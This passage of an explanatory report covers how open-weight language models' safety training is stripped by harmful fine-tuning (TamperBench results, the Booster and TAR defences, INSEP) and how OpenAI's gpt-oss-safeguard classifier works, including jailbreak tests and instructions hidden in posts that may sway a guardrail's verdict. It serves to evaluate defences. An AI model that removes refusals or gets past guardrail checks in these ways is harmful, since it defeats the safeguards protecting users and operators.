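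So far, these defences have mostly failed under strong tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families under nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. A grader scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to replies that complied in specific and convincing detail.

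For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They ruled out any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, by more than 10%. Without that limit, some models seemed very harmful but had lost most of their knowledge, so their answers might have been of little use to an attacker.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended Llama model reached 0.88. TAR, the best defence, lowered this to 0.76, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the exam even before tampering, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. As with DINM, part of a method's safety gain can come from making the model less capable overall.

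Hossain and colleagues also tested a much weaker attack, closer to what the developers of some defences had in mind. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no setting of Booster kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested. This may help explain a gap that Hossain and colleagues note in earlier research. Papers on these defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of harmful training, but when outsiders test them, the best withstand only several hundred.

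The study didn't include gpt-oss, and most of its models had at most 8 billion parameters. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less so than deliberate tampering. A business that fine-tunes gpt-oss on its customer-service records could unintentionally remove some of the model's refusals.

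*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence, which trains a model so that its internal states for harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart, while it still refuses the harmful ones. This is meant to deprive attackers of the signal they need to find and remove the refusal feature. INSEP had the best average score of seven defences across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on a measure that also penalized incoherent replies and unnecessary refusals. But the five attacks tested did not include harmful fine-tuning, which defeated most of the defences in TamperBench.

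### Fixes that have to be adopted

As with a public guardrail, a corrected version of gpt-oss would help only where operators install it, and Tse and colleagues note that there is no guarantee they will. Many products may rely on the same few open models, so one flaw can persist in all of them. The original developer also can't see how people use their copies, which makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard is failing.

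Once an operator has downloaded a model, nobody else can quietly change it the way Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's help with AI development. The operator can test one version thoroughly and keep using it, or return to it after a failed change, as long as someone has kept the file. Outside researchers can study the weights directly and repeat the developer's tests.

But the operator is then responsible for safeguards that a hosting company would normally provide. OpenAI says some businesses will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

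### A guardrail that reads the policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on October 29, 2025, partly to meet that need. OpenAI made its two sizes by fine-tuning the two gpt-oss models. The operator gives it a written policy and a piece of content, such as a user's message or a whole conversation. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator then decides what to do.

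To build an ordinary classifier, developers write a policy, label thousands of examples according to it, and train the classifier on those examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier infers the rules from the examples without being given the policy, so changing the policy requires retraining. Changing one of Anthropic's constitutions also requires retraining, although language models write most of the examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy is part of the input at inference time, so the operator can change it just by editing the text.

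Suppose a gaming forum bans posts that sell cheating software but allows discussion of it. If the moderators later decide to ban download links too, they can add a sentence to the policy, and the change takes effect with the next post. If the new sentence blocks too many harmless posts, they can delete it. They still need labelled posts to test each version of the policy.

The approach comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks, without waiting to retrain a classifier.

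### Accuracy and cost

In OpenAI's main test, each model received several policies at once and had to classify a text correctly under all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), a technical report on the two safeguard models, gives the results of this test and F1 scores on two public datasets.

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
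|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The test behind the 46% accuracy is strict because a model must be right about every policy for a text to count as correct. If a text came with five policies and a model had an independent 85% chance of being right about each, it would get all five right only 44% of the time. OpenAI didn't publish the number of policies or separate rates for misses and false alarms, so an operator can't use the 46% figure to predict how many harmless posts the model would block.

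Both safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they came from on all three tests, so the extra training helped. The larger safeguard model was hardly better than the smaller one, and slightly worse on ToxicChat, so many operators could probably save money by using the smaller one.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially for complex risks. In the scores that Lenin and colleagues collected, for example, two much smaller trained guardrails did better on prompts than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Those tests used fixed definitions of harm, which favour trained classifiers. A forum with an unusual rule and few labelled examples has more reason to choose gpt-oss-safeguard.

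The other weakness is that reasoning about every item takes time and computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. Its two-tier filters reduce the computing power needed by sending only some content to Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel so that users don't have to wait, and steps in if it finds unsafe content. An operator who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard would have to build a similar arrangement to check a large volume of traffic.

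The report has little evidence on rewording. OpenAI tested the safeguard models with jailbreaks and in 14 languages, but it tested them as chatbots, a use it advises against, rather than as classifiers. One of these tests is still a reason for caution. The developer's message told the model not to output a certain phrase, and the user tried to trick the model into outputting it. The smaller safeguard model resisted 43.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for gpt-oss-20b. Guardrails often read text written by people who want to get past them, so operators should check whether instructions hidden in a post can change its classification.

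OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the operator supplied. A moderator who has to explain a decision to a user should therefore check the reasoning against the policy.
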